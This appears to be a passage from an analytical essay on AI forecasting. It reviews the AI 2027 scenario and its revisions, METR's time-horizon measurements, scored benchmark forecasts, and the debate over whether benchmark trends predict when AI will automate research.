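The question's terms may help explain this. A system must pass a two-hour Turing test with adversarial judges, assemble a complicated model car, and do well on written tests of knowledge and programming. Few companies have a commercial reason to build one system to do all of this, and none needs a model that can pass for a person under two hours of hostile questioning. The forecast date therefore depends partly on whether forecasters expect anybody to try. The Turing test also makes the result depend partly on impressions, because the judges may go by the system's manner, as they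 did with GPT-4.5 and its persona.

### AI 2027 and its revisions

A scenario is a forecast made up of many connected claims. *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes month by month how AI companies might automate their own research and reach superintelligence by the end of 2027. It combines trends, including METR's, with the writers' judgement about how one development would lead to the next.

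Early in 2026, the forecasters graded their scenario's predictions for 2025. The measurable quantities had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. At that pace, a development predicted for two years after the scenario's publication would take about three years. The quantitative grades are more reliable because many of the qualitative predictions leave room for interpretation. For example, one prediction was that AI agents would look impressive in selected examples but be unreliable in practice. Most people would agree that this happened, but only on the basis of impressions, and the forecasters were grading their own predictions.

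Commenters on tdo's *tdko's Shortform* (2025), a LessWrong thread, had noticed the shortfall in August 2025. The scenario predicted 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of that month, and the best model had about 75%. OpenAI later found faulty problems in the benchmark that limited honest scores to about 84%, so a model could hardly have reached 85% without having seen the answers. Another commenter pointed to the scenario's faster curve for the 80% time horizon, which reached four hours at the end of 2025, when Opus 4.5 had only 27 minutes. The forecast was about nine times Opus 4.5's figure, but it was only a few months early, since METR's chart, on the revised suite, shows Claude Mythos Preview at about four hours in early 2026.

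Kokotajlo and his colleagues have kept revising their forecasts in public. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An Automated Coder is defined as AI so good that a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using it. Most of the reasons for the change were measurements, such as METR's new suite and a faster doubling time. However, Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% horizon he thought such a system would need, from three years to one, "due to the impressiveness of Opus 4.6". On a plain exponential with his doubling time of four months, that adjustment alone brings the milestone more than six months closer. A reader who saw only the resulting date would not know that an expert's impression of one model had influenced it.

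By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, thought relying on the horizon had "huge weaknesses". They did not know which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. They added two other measures, the revenue of AI companies and uplift, which is how many times as fast a company's software engineers work with AI as without it. To extrapolate uplift, they subtracted one and estimated how quickly the remainder doubles. If engineers are 1.5 times as fast today, one doubling makes them twice as fast and the next three times as fast. Uplift is closer to what forecasters want to know, but much of the evidence for it comes from engineers' own reports, and METR's first trial with programmers showed how wrong such reports can be.

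METR then published its report on Anthropic. According to Infobae, METR put the increase in pace at 1.3 to 3 times, with about 80% of the current acceleration due to AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, converted this to a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI alone, five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given this less than a 4% chance. They now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, meaning AI that a company would choose over a team of the best human researchers. Their simpler extrapolations give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. Their main model gives February 2027 when they keep only the runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up today.

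Agreement among these methods is weaker support than it seems, because several of them start from the same few months of data on Anthropic. The February date has the further problem that it comes from a model that gave only a 4% chance to what actually happened. One can keep the runs that fit and read off their predictions, but the low probability is also evidence against the model. If a rival model had given the same result a 20% chance, the result would favour the rival by a likelihood ratio of five. Lifland and colleagues discuss where their model might have gone wrong and say they reached no strong conclusions.

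How surprising the acceleration is also depends on METR's estimate. At the bottom of METR's range, with 80% of the increase due to AI, the speed-up from AI would be about 1.24 times. According to thezvi, Greenblatt had expected 1.15 to 1.3 times for this year, so that result would not have surprised him. METR is confident that faster growth in computation did not cause the acceleration, but Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Outsiders can't settle this from the redacted report. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Cotra, who is alarmed herself, as saying that the debate most needs "a far greater quantity and quality of concrete evidence."

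### Forecasts that have come due

Researchers have scored some AI forecasts as a set, which avoids selecting only the embarrassing ones. In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a statistician at Berkeley, paid forecasters to predict results on four benchmarks. One was MATH, a set of competition problems on which the best model then scored about 7%. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022 and a little over 50% by 2025, and Steinhardt found even the second figure surprisingly high. Google's Minerva scored 50.3% in June 2022. The forecasters also underestimated progress on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, but overestimated it on a benchmark of how well image classifiers resist deliberate distortions.

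In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for superforecasters and experts on various risks. One question was whether AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The superforecasters gave this a 2.3% chance and the AI experts 8.6%. In July 2025, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached the gold-medal score.

An event with a probability of 2.3% should happen about once in 43 times, so one such miss proves little. But the superforecasters also gave less than a 10% chance to the scores that models had reached on MATH and MMLU by 2025. Anyone who underestimated how fast language models would improve was bound to get all three questions wrong, so these misses amount to one large error about the rate of progress rather than three independent ones. The experts made the same error to a smaller degree.

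Like Simon and Dostert, Geoffrey Hinton expected AI to advance sooner than it did. In 2016, he said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Hospitals still need radiologists. Hinton later said he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis, which is one task in a radiologist's job.

Even forecasts made this year have needed correction. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates how long a task the model can do without first writing out any reasoning. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had forecast that this horizon would pass seven minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. They now put Astra's horizon at 15 to 40 minutes, though they caution that Astra is close to the limit of what the test can measure.

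| Forecast | Made in | Expected | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, June 2022 | 2021 | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2022 | 2.3% chance (superforecasters), 8.6% (experts) | Reached in July 2025 |
| SWE-bench Verified, August 2025 | 2025 | 85% | About 75% |
| 50% time horizon, end of 2026 | January 2026 | 24 hours | About a working week, reported in November |
| Horizon without written reasoning | 2026 | 7 minutes by 2028 | Probably 15 to 40 minutes in 2026 |

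Since 2021, scored forecasts of benchmark performance have more often been too low than too high. The famous forecasts that predicted progress too early, such as Hinton's and Simon's, were mostly about whole jobs or everything a person can do. A forecaster could therefore be right that the next benchmark will be solved sooner than people think and still predict general AI much too early.

### From benchmarks to general AI

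A forecaster who uses a benchmark trend to predict when general AI will arrive has to decide which score would be enough, because the benchmark doesn't determine that. Greenblatt, who is unusually explicit about this, expects AI to fully automate research engineering about two years after it can do month-long benchmark tasks with 80% reliability. He expects it to automate all AI research three to 18 months after that. At the current doubling time, two years is between six and seven doublings, or about a hundredfold increase in the length of tasks AI can complete. His estimate of this gap is a judgement, and it affects his date more than whether that length doubles every 90 days or every 110.

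Sceptics argue that the gap is large because benchmark tasks are tidy. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) says that when an agent attempted some of the real tasks from METR's first trial with programmers, its code often passed every test but very rarely passed a manual review. The November update included tasks that require judgement, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at rating philosophical arguments. Developers can reward a model for code that runs, but it is much harder to reward it for choosing a research question that turns out well three years later.

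Naam uses data that OpenAI and Google have published about their own work to estimate that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Horizons projected from benchmark scores are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. METR's choice of people to time might account for up to a factor of ten of this difference, since an expert in a field can finish a task much faster than a skilled newcomer. Even a factor of ten would leave a three- or fourfold difference.

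People who trust the trend reply that exponential growth would close such gaps quickly. A factor of 33 is five doublings, or 18 months at the current pace. METR has also found similar growth in other fields, from mathematics contests to simulated robotics, though the horizons there start at different levels. On this view, AI will do messy work a year or two after it does tidy work of the same length. Naam disagrees because he thinks the real-world horizon is growing much more slowly and the gap is widening every month.

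OpenAI's figures give some support to both sides. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that from March to October, its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. If METR's curve is fitted to the middle of these ranges, the 50% horizon rises from about 51 minutes to 133, doubling every five months, while the 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. This calculation is rough, because each curve rests on two points and the 80% figures lie far outside the range that OpenAI reports. But it suggests that agents have become much more likely to manage a long task and hardly more dependable on a short one. The 50% horizon may matter most to a company that can run ten attempts and keep the best, but a company that can't easily check the results has to care about the 80%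 horizon.

The trend's defenders also argue that AI can bring general AI closer without being general itself, as long as it speeds up AI research. OpenAI's agents succeed at 79% of the tasks that involve monitoring training runs but at only 25% of those that involve writing the code for running finished models. If progress is limited by the work agents do poorly, they will help less than their average score suggests. Lifland and colleagues expect automation to spread to that work quickly, and METR saw no major bottleneck for the next 12 months, though it has little confidence in that conclusion.

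A good record of forecasting benchmarks doesn't tell us whom to believe about the long-term future of AI. When the Forecasting Research Institute scored its 2022 tournament, it found hardly any relation between participants' near-term accuracy and how worried they were about AI in the long run. Lifland and colleagues' forecast falls due at the end of 2027, much sooner than an expert's forecast for 2050. But it assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much, so it can't be scored if companies follow the forecasters' advice to slow down.
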